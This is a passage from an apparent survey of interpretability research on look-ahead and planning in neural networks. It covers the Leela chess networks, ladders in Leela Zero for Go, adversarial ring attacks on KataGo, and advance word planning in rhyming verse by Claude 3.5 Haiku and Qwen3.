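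*Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent network that appears to move along a route. It runs for 50 internal steps on an image of a 39 × 39 maze and predicts the whole route at each step. Plots show its attention scanning a path through the maze while the network predicts the correct moves. This fits look-ahead along a single route, but it also fits a network that has already found the route and is outputting it. Blocking its attention to a cell far along the path would help to distinguish the two. If the network is still working out the route, the moves it predicts before that cell should also change.

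## Causal tests of look-ahead in chess and Go networks

Researchers made most of the maze solvers to see how networks solve mazes, whereas the chess network Leela and the Go network Leela Zero were designed to win games, not to be easy to study. Researchers have read much of the Sokoban agent's algorithm from its weights, but Leela and Leela Zero are too large for that, so they rely on patching, ablation and probes instead.

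### Leela and its puzzles

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, 109 million parameters and one token per square of the board. The input for each square includes which piece stands there and a fixed code for the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. Every layer updates a state of 768 numbers per square. After the last layer, the policy head scores each move from the final states of only the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Anything Leela computes about a move must therefore reach one of those two squares to affect the move's score. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

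Leela was trained to predict the visit counts from an earlier model's tree searches and the results of the games, but not the lines the searches explored. If Leela represents future moves, it must have learned to because doing so helps predict the search's choice. Leela's developers have since released larger networks trained on the same kind of data, including one with 191 million parameters that *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses as its starting point.

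To find positions in which Leela was likely to look ahead, Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play that follows. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the solver's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the solver's next. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

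To remove easy puzzles, they dropped every puzzle in which a small chess network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. This selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% before filtering.

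Patching also required an altered board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept variants in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the small network's evaluation of that move barely changed. In the example, a new black pawn that attacks g6 would probably fail this test, because it would change even a weak network's evaluation. A black pawn on g5 might pass, since it matters only when the rook reaches h4 two moves later.

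### The landing square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the state of one square at one layer with the state that square had on the altered board. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. The table converts three of their results into probabilities.

| Drop in log odds | If the move had 50% | If the move had 90% |
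|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also patched each of the other squares, leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square. The most influential of these 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

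Of the two squares they left out, the altered square dominates in the early layers because it is the only difference between the two inputs, and the first move's landing square dominates at the end because the policy head reads it. In the example, the important information is on the altered square, h6, in an early layer, on h4 in the middle of the network, and on g6 near the end. This order fits look-ahead, because the change on h6 affects whether the knight sacrifice is good only by affecting whether the rook's checkmate works.

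The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing it does not make the first move any worse.

### How the information travels

Some attention head must carry information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues patched the 360 heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention entries was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, that entry carries information from h4 to g6.

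Setting this one entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. This is a very specific result for a network with about 1.5 million attention entries. In most puzzles, though, the effect was smaller than 1.5, so other heads probably carry some of the information.

Look-ahead also requires working out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left open the connection back to the piece's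 starting square so that Leela could still represent the move itself. In puzzles with further moves after the third, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

Probes then showed that the future move is readable. The probe imitates the way L12H12 matches squares. If *h*ₓ is Leela's state on square *x* and *t* is the first move's landing square, the probe gives each square *y* the score

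(*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ)

where *U* and *V* are learned matrices, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for where the third move lands. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from. The accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Several of these effects depend on the sacrifices. The results were generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the L12H12 entry that carries information back from the third move had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the parts they identified may specialise in sacrifices.

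The original experiments also covered only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated them on 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranks the correct move first but later layers override it. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, the one entry in L12H12 had a larger effect than the other 4,095 combined. The evidence for look-ahead therefore does not depend on Leela choosing the right move, although it still comes from a single trained network.

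### Look-ahead or a long pattern

A heuristic that uses the same squares could also produce these results. Suppose Leela had learned that a knight move to g6 is good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen covers g8 and a rook can reach h4 safely. That rule would depend on h4, so patching h4 would change the choice of move, and a probe might decode the rook move, even though the network was only recognising a pattern that spans three moves.

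The difference between look-ahead and a stored pattern would appear in unfamiliar positions. Suppose a black bishop could drop back to h6 and block the check. A network that works out the position after the rook move could apply its general knowledge of blocking, while one with a stored pattern would have to learn this exception separately. There is a continuous range between the two, because a pattern can cover one arrangement of pieces, its mirror image, any rook check along a file, or any check at all.

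The results favour a fairly general mechanism. The same two probe matrices work across thousands of puzzles, and blocking the piece-movement heads has a large effect only when they match the piece that will move. But none of the experiments tested combinations missing from Leela's training. One such test would be to remove a mating pattern from the value head's training data but keep it in the policy head's. A network that follows the moves to their result should still evaluate the position as won. Another test would be to write a different third move into the activations and check whether Leela's first move changes to suit it. Jenner and colleagues removed or corrupted information about the third move, which shows that Leela depends on it, but they did not substitute a different move.

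Using more of the network's layers does not by itself show look-ahead either. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* found that, for knight forks, the most influential attention heads lie deeper in the network at higher skill levels. But Jenner and colleagues give the fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, as an example of a tactic that a network might recognise from its shape alone.

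### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network on longer lines. Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares where the moves land, numbering each new square in order. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because its first two moves land on one square and its third lands on another. Averages over all puzzles hide large differences between these types.

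Patching the fifth move's landing square lowered the odds of the correct first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The size of the effect depended on how the third, fourth and fifth moves relate:

| Type | Third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent replies on the square the solver has just moved to, and the solver then plays elsewhere | Strong |
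| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The solver's fifth move lands on the square of the opponent's reply | Weak |

The same order held for the third move in three-move puzzles. For the seventh move, which Cruz tested on a separate set of 2,200 puzzles with longer lines, it held only loosely, and the effects were small. Probes recovered the seventh move's square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network, so Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

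In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first and third moves' squares. In a few types of seven-move puzzle, it carried a little from the seventh move's square to the first move's square. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and L12H17 mattered more otherwise. A few types of puzzle, such as 12334, did not fit the pattern.

The reuse suggests that Leela applies one learned mechanism to moves at several distances rather than a separate rule for each depth, but it is not evidence of an iterated update. A transformer runs each head on all squares at once, so L12H12 can process the third and fifth moves in parallel. To pass information from the fifth move to the third and then from the third to the first, this head would have to run twice, and layer 12 runs only once.

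The opponent's moves are harder to explain. Probes could decode the second and fourth moves from Leela's states, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. Leela's use of this information may be spread across several components, or the probes may be decoding something that doesn't affect its choice of move. This gap matters because a minimax search would need the opponent's replies.

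### Two lines of play

To test whether Leela also considers alternative lines, Cruz looked for positions with exactly two serious options. Leela had to assign at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and at least 70% to both the reply and the third move in each line. The two lines had to use different squares for their first and third moves, and neither could lead to checkmate. Of 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 qualified.

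With the lines labeled A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too. In most cases, L12H12 carried information from each line's third move to the same line's first move, with little crossing between the lines.

Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves. The result supports the view that Leela represents two candidates and some of their consequences, since the odds depended on the third moves of both lines. It is weaker evidence that the lines compete inside the network, because the final softmax alone makes A more likely whenever B's score falls. A test for comparison inside the network would have to check whether patching B's third move also changes Leela's state for A before the output.

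The averages may also hide differences between puzzles. The plotted groups contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each, and Cruz notes that Leela noticeably preferred one of the two first moves in half to two thirds of the puzzles. If Leela worked out only line A in some puzzles and only line B in others, the averages could still show an effect for both. Researchers who traced sparse pathways for rival moves avoided this problem because they could examine single positions.

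Cruz also built positions by hand in which two different first moves each force checkmate, because the Lichess collection seemed to contain none of the right type. In these positions, L12H12 did connect the third move of one line to the first move of the other. This could be a sign that the network compares the two lines, but it could equally be an error in the head's output on positions unlike those in its training data. Leela did not always choose a move that forced checkmate in these positions, even in fairly simple ones.

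Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The two-line results make it less likely that Leela relies on a single stored line, but a pattern matcher could also recognise two tactical patterns in one position and score each.

### Ladders in Go

Go has a pattern, the ladder, that tests depth more cleanly. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group one such point, the defender extends to get two, and the attacker cuts it back to one. The stones zigzag across the board this way until they reach the edge, where the group is captured. If another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes. A player may have to read about 60 moves ahead to see how a ladder ends, according to xela's Go forum post *How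 LZ reads out ladders*.

Nearly every move in a ladder is forced, so a ladder tests look-ahead along one line without requiring the network to compare candidate moves. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied how Leela Zero evaluates ladders. Leela Zero is a convolutional network with 40 blocks of layers and 47 million parameters, trained to predict the results of tree search. Its only inputs are the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. The stronger Go program KataGo also receives hand-made features, including one for ladders, so Du thought it less useful for this question.

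Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differ by one breaker stone. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. To find what caused the difference, Du patched activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one. Patching only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, which would lower the mean probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the change.

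This channel appears to record the answer as early as the architecture allows. Each block can carry information at most two squares in any direction, so on one of Du's boards the breaker cannot affect the ladder move before the fourth block. By then, the channel already differs sharply between the two boards. Use of this signal is spread across many other parts of the network.

Another of Du's tests suggests that Leela Zero's speed comes from a heuristic rather than from playing out the ladder in its early layers. Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. The channel therefore seems to register a stone in a certain direction whether or not a ladder is heading towards it, and other parts of the network must recognise the ladder itself. Du found 154 combinations of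 channel and layer that help form the signal, but they recovered only about 40% of its effect, so how the channel detects the breaker is still unclear.

Two other findings fit a learned rule better than a general procedure for reading ladders. Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run, although a player would treat them alike. It also judged ladders much worse when their starting shape was shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used. Du attributes the trouble with longer ladders to their rarity in training, since strong players seldom play them out. A network that simulated the moves should depend less on how often it had seen a particular length.

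Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later tested whether attention helps by training two ten-block Go networks on a million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, and the other replaced three of them with transformer blocks. They then froze both networks and trained a small output head on each to predict whether the defender escapes a ladder. The predictions were right for 59.15% of test ladders with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Half of the ladders in the dataset end in escape, but the scoring also counted uncertain answers as wrong, so 50% is not an exact chance level.

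The comparison suggests that direct connections between distant points help a network represent how a ladder ends, but it doesn't show how either network gets the answer or whether the answer affects its moves. Ju and colleagues also show attention maps in which a head focuses on the stones that matter to an escape, but they did not ablate those connections to test their effect, as Jenner and colleagues did with connections in Leela.

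### Groups that form a ring

Strong Go networks can also misjudge the whole board in ways that correct reading would prevent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks in which an opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The researchers ran the network without tree search and compared its activations on boards with a complete ring to its activations on boards where changing one or two stones had broken the ring. The network's evaluations of the two boards often differed dramatically.

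A comment under Du's post proposes a mechanism. In Go, a group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can never fill both. A network might count eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone along a group. If the group forms a ring, a partial count could travel all the way round and add to itself, making a group without two eyes look safe. If this is right, the network applies an iterated update that fails on loops, much as dead-end filling fails in mazes with loops. The comment suggests tracing how networks count eyes, since the count only has to reach two and errors would be easy to recognise.

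Convolution cannot be the only cause, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer was still vulnerable to the attack. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the attacking program beat the mixed network of Ju and colleagues in 23.91% of games and the convolutional version in 70.44%.

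## Rival moves, values and the final choice in a chess network

The patching experiments on Leela tested squares and connections that researchers had picked in advance. They showed that future moves affect the choice, but not how the network gets from several possible moves to one. Cruz's puzzles with two good lines did not show this either. Two more recent studies cover the whole network. One splits its computation into thousands of small features and traces which of them support each move. The other reads out the preferred move after every layer.

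### Splitting the network into features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines BT4, a wider version of the Leela network used in the patching experiments. Without tree search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five.

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each square by itself. The individual numbers in both are hard to interpret, because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for every part, which imitates its output with only a few components active at a time. The substitute for a feed-forward part is a transcoder. For an input *x* from one square, it computes

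*z* = Top-K(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*y* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature. Top-K keeps the 30 largest of the 16,384 entries and sets the rest to zero. The result, *y*, approximates the original output. The substitute for attention also has 16,384 features per layer, with 30 active on each square. Each of these features moves a single number to its square, and a researcher can see which other squares the number came from.

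Many features have a simple meaning, and the researchers tested their labels with hand-written rules. One feature is active only on enemy knights, and its rule held every time. Tactical labels are less reliable. One feature marks squares where the player's queen or rook can give check, and its rule held in 64.5% of cases.

To build a pathway for a move, the researchers run the original network, subtract one feature's contribution from the state, and record how the move's probability changes. They repeat this for every active feature and keep the most influential ones (200 in the main example). They link two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one's strength by more than a tenth. This gives each candidate move its own graph of the features that lead to it.

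The substitutes are imperfect, capturing at least 60% of the variation in the original outputs. Attention in the middle layers is among the hardest to reproduce, so a pathway could miss part of the look-ahead. Still, in a mate in two that starts with a knight sacrifice on g6, the pathway includes features for the later rook attack from h4 and a feature in the last layer that brings this information to g6. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found by patching.

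### A checkmate in second place

The study's main example is the position mentioned earlier, where BT4 gives 28.8% to a checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. White mates by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen.

The pathway for the mating move carries information about why the move is mate. White's bishop on d3 will protect the queen on h7, and three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the move's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice their contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this changes the network's state more than removing the contribution would, possibly to values the network never produces.

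Black's rook on f7 cannot protect the pawn on h7 because a black knight on g7 blocks it. A feature for squares that the rook covers is therefore active on g7 but not on h7. In a second edit, the researchers copied this activation to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%, and several later features for a queen attack on h7 weakened or disappeared. The network thus combines information about attackers and defenders to judge the result of this move, though only one move ahead.

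The researchers trace the network's uncertainty to White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. They removed the pawn from the board and, in a separate test, removed the feature that detects it. The table gives each move's score before the softmax, with its probability in brackets.

| Move | Original | Without the pawn | Without the pawn's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
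| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.26%) | −0.79 (1.20%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.61%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

In their explanation, the network gives too much weight to the safety the pawn provides. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and removing the pawn's feature caused a 37% drop in a later feature that tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. A warning about rook threats also moved from g2 to g7, which should make the pawn capture look riskier. But both links had small effects when tested directly. Steering the queen feature raised the probability of the mating move by 3.62 percentage points, and copying the rook warning to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. Removing the pawn's feature had raised the probability of the mating move by 62 points, so most of the pawn's influence remains unexplained.

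When the pawn disappeared, the raw scores of the two rival moves fell, which alone would have lifted the mating move's softmax probability from 28.8% to about 73%. The mating move's own raw score also rose by about 1.5, which the probabilities don't show. Competition inside the network would produce this rise, but so would a pawn feature that feeds into all three scores by separate routes. Weakening only the pathway of the pawn capture, and checking whether the mating move's raw score rises, would separate the two explanations.

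### Separate pathways or compared candidates

The same study measures how separate the pathways of the two most probable moves generally are. Path overlap is the number of features that two pathways share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two pathways have 100 features each and share 13, their overlap is 13/187, or 7.0%.

| Positions | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
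| Top move ahead by more than 80 points | 1.63% |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% |
| Top two moves made by the same piece | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

Path cohesion is how much removing a feature affects later features in the same pathway, on average, and path coupling is how much it affects features in the rival pathway. In positions with a clear favourite, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. The researchers conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

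A network that scored each move independently would give the same results. Its policy head already favours this arrangement. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a head that computes one vector for leaving each square and another for arriving there. The score of a move from *s* to *t* is the product of the two vectors, scaled by their length *d*:

score(*s* → *t*) = *q*ₛ · *k*ₜ / √*d*

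So the head scores the queen's capture on h7 using only the states of h3 and h7. In BT4, the features that affect a move become concentrated on its two squares over the later layers, until nearly all of the effect comes from those squares. If the network compares this capture with the pawn capture before the softmax, the result of that comparison has to reach h3 or h7 through attention.

Low average coupling does not rule out such a comparison, because an average could easily hide a few strong connections. Two pathways of 100 features each form 10,000 pairs, so twenty connections strong enough to suppress a rival feature completely would add only 0.2% to the average. In positions with a clear favourite, the second-ranked move has a probability below 10%, so there may be little to compare. Nobody has cut specific connections between BT4's rival moves, as researchers did between rival routes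 in the Sokoban agent.

The overlap figures have a different weakness. They are based on changes in probability, so they can miss features that both leading moves rely on, because a feature that raises the scores of two moves equally hardly changes their relative probabilities. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* avoids this problem by measuring the raw score of one move at a time. It studies Maia-3, a network that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves at a chosen skill rating. The experimenter removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that affected a move.

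Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper for every kind of move tested, including moves the network was increasingly unlikely to play. In positions where the main move was a fork, the average shifted by 0.22 to 0.29 layers for the best alternative and by 0.21 to 0.32 for the most tempting blunder. Late layers therefore still affect the scores of unlikely moves. Because the measure ignores the direction of each effect, it cannot show whether those layers compute where the moves lead or only lower their scores. A head can lower a move's score without comparing it with other moves. The paper cites earlier work on a Maia-3 head that suppresses aimless knight moves, which a heuristic about one kind of move would explain.

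BT4 also has features that track the value of the whole position. In the last layer, one is active on every square when the network predicts a very likely win, and another when it predicts a very likely loss. The rules for these labels held in 89.9% and 83.1% of cases, respectively. Because these features cover the whole board, they don't by themselves favour any particular move. None of the features listed in the paper represents the value of a single candidate move, though the list is a small sample.

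### A move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They used a technique called the logit lens to read out the network's preferred move after each layer. For a given layer, they switched off everything that later layers would add, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result to the policy head. They then had the versions of the network read out at different layers play one another. The strength of each version is given below in Elo, the rating scale for chess players, on which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%.

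| Readout after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength barely changes over a long stretch of layers, then rises by more than 1,100 points in the last three. A network that looked one move further ahead in every layer should have improved more evenly. The jump begins at layer 12, where attention head L12H12 carries information about the third move back to the first. This suggests that look-ahead contributes to the jump, although other late computations could too.

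The layers reorder the moves while the spread of their probabilities (the entropy) stays roughly constant. Either search or a series of heuristics could produce this pattern.

### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues call 8,648 puzzles "forgotten" because later layers override a correct move from a middle layer. They kept only puzzles where the network gives each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves have been played, so it can play out the win. The same filters left 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. Leela networks of other sizes also forget solutions.

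In one example, Black can win by sacrificing the queen on f1 and mating on the next move, but the network finally prefers a queen retreat. The table shows both moves.

| Readout after | Queen sacrifice on f1 | Queen retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 37.0% |

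After the first layer, the sacrifice had a probability of 45.7%, and the next three moves in the ranking were also queen captures. A simple bias toward captures can explain this, so a correct move in an early layer does not show that the network has solved the puzzle. The rise at layer 12 is more likely to reflect look-ahead. Cutting the single L12H12 connection from the third move's square to the first move's square also lowered the sacrifice's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

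Look-ahead still operates in most forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the third move had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of those the researchers could test this way. To see how often the middle-layer solution depends on look-ahead, they took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection and a similar one in layer 13 meant the right move no longer ranked first in 44.4% of cases, compared with 7.5% for comparable connections. The 44.4% is a lower bound on how often the solution depends on look-ahead, since the information can travel by other routes, but some of the remaining solutions may come from heuristics that happen to be right.

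The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move. After the last layer's attention, 63.4% of the puzzles are still solved, so most of the reversals happen in the feed-forward part that follows. That part processes each square separately, using only the information already there, so it cannot bring together moves from different squares to compare them. The override therefore looks more like a late correction to the scores than a comparison of worked-out lines of play.

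To measure the change in preferences, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written terms from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the change that each move *m* makes to a term *c*, weighted by the probability that the layer gives the move:

Δ*c*(ℓ) = Σₘ πℓ(*m*) Δ*c*(*m*)

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, its preference for king safety is 14 − 12 = +2. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the enemy king and made threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

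They then steered the network at layer 13 to reduce this caution about the opponent's threats, which raised the share of puzzles it solved in a general set from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

The steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so recovering a solution does not prove that the network had already found it. It also made the network miss 129 puzzles that it had solved without steering. Puzzle solutions are usually forcing moves, so any push towards aggression should help. A bias towards captures, checks and sacrifices explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety terms worked better than that bias predicted. The case for an override is strongest where the look-ahead connection matters and the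 right move leads until the last layer.

### A value for the position but none for the move

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head favors the correct move when it evaluates the positions after the moves, each in a separate forward pass. It does not detect the win when given only the puzzle position, so the 97.0% figure does not show that it does better than the policy head on the same input.

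| Average winning chance given by the value head | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| At the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| After the correct first move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In the queen sacrifice example, the network gave Black a 96.0% chance of losing before the sacrifice and a 99.8% chance of winning after it. The network can evaluate the position that the move leads to, but it does not do so, or does not use the evaluation, when choosing the move.

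The value head's estimates resemble an average more than a maximum. If *V*(*s*) is the value of position *s*, and π(*m*) the probability of a move that leads to *s*ₘ, a player who picks moves with those probabilities has

*V*(*s*) = Σₘ π(*m*) *V*(*s*ₘ)

with values always from that player's side. Sandmann and colleagues computed the right-hand side for the forgotten puzzles and got a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The correct move contributes 12.8 points, because it has a probability of 16.9% and wins 75.7% of the time when weighted in this way. Shannon's procedure would take the best move instead of the average and give at least 75.6%. If the network runs anything like that procedure in these positions, the result does not reach the value head.

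Choosing moves by value from outside the network shows how much weaker its own choices are. Monroe and colleagues tested a 191-million-parameter Leela network in two ways. In one, it played the policy head's top move after a single forward pass. In the other, it evaluated the position after each legal move and played the move with the best value.

| Network | Choice by | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
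| Transformer | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Transformer | Value | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Convolutional | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Convolutional | Value | 2168 | 92.5% |

A network that already compared the values of its candidate moves as accurately as its value head can judge them would gain nothing from the second method. The comparison favors the value head, which gets a forward pass for every move, about 20 times the computation by the researchers' estimate. It is still a useful test for the value-estimate signature. Using a probe to find a position's value inside a network reveals little about how the network chooses a move, because it can estimate the value after a move accurately without using that estimate to select the move.

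### What the tree search would have played

The policy head learns to imitate tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search itself favored the cautious moves. They ran it with the settings that produced the network's training data. It placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution, which was its most visited move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

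The last layer is still useful overall. In puzzles that the network solves, its top move just before the last layer is right only 76.7% of the time. In forgotten puzzles, the output before the last layer is closer than the final output to the search's choice in 77.5% of cases. A preference for safe moves that helps in ordinary games would produce both results.

When Leela plays as a full engine, the search can correct the override, but slowly. The search gives rarely tried moves a bonus proportional to the policy head's probability, so it takes longer to start exploring a winning move with a low probability. The table shows the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, for different limits on the number of positions searched.

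| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the last layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Policy from the layer before | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice and uses that value to choose the move. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a model without such a search cannot correct an override, so it outputs the wrong move.

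## Words chosen in advance by language models

Rhyming verse gives a language model something like a goal, even though the model has no board or legal moves. The last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier one, and the words before it have to lead there sensibly. A model could write the line without planning and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

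Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, chooses words in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's feed-forward parts with 30 million sparse features, much like the transcoders used on Leela, and traced the word "rabbit" back through them. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. The word features later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected to find improvisation.

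The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between by activating features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different structure, "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, steering changed the final word only when they applied it at the newline.

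The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features do not capture every plan, or the model does not always plan. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published poem is one of the cases where the method worked.

### A planned word without a visible comparison

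The carrot poem example partly fits the description of a search. Two candidate end words are active at once, at least one of them affects the output, and the model works back from the end word to the words that lead to it.

How the model chooses between the candidates is much less clear. The experiments don't show whether the strengths of the "rabbit" and "habit" features reflect how good a line each word would allow, or only how strongly each word is associated with "carrot" and "grab it". Suppressing "rabbit" makes "habit" more likely, but the output softmax alone could cause that, as with Leela's rival moves. Suppressing "rabbit" and measuring the "habit" features on the newline would test for competition inside the model.

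The model does not seem to check its plan very strictly. When steered towards "green" after a line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is fluent but doesn't rhyme. A search that tested each end word against the rhyme should have rejected "green", unless the steering was strong enough to override the test. The poems are therefore good evidence that the model looks ahead to a chosen word, but weak evidence that it searches among several.

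### How the circuit changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen count a model's behaviour as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin", where a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas" but doesn't need that representation to write "is".

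One study compared five sizes of Qwen3 on choosing "a" or "an" before a noun such as "accountant".

| Model size | Choice of "an" where it is correct | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always "a" instead | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Sometimes right, improving with size | Far fewer active when the model is wrong |
| 14B | Right in over 80% of cases | Many active, whether right or wrong |

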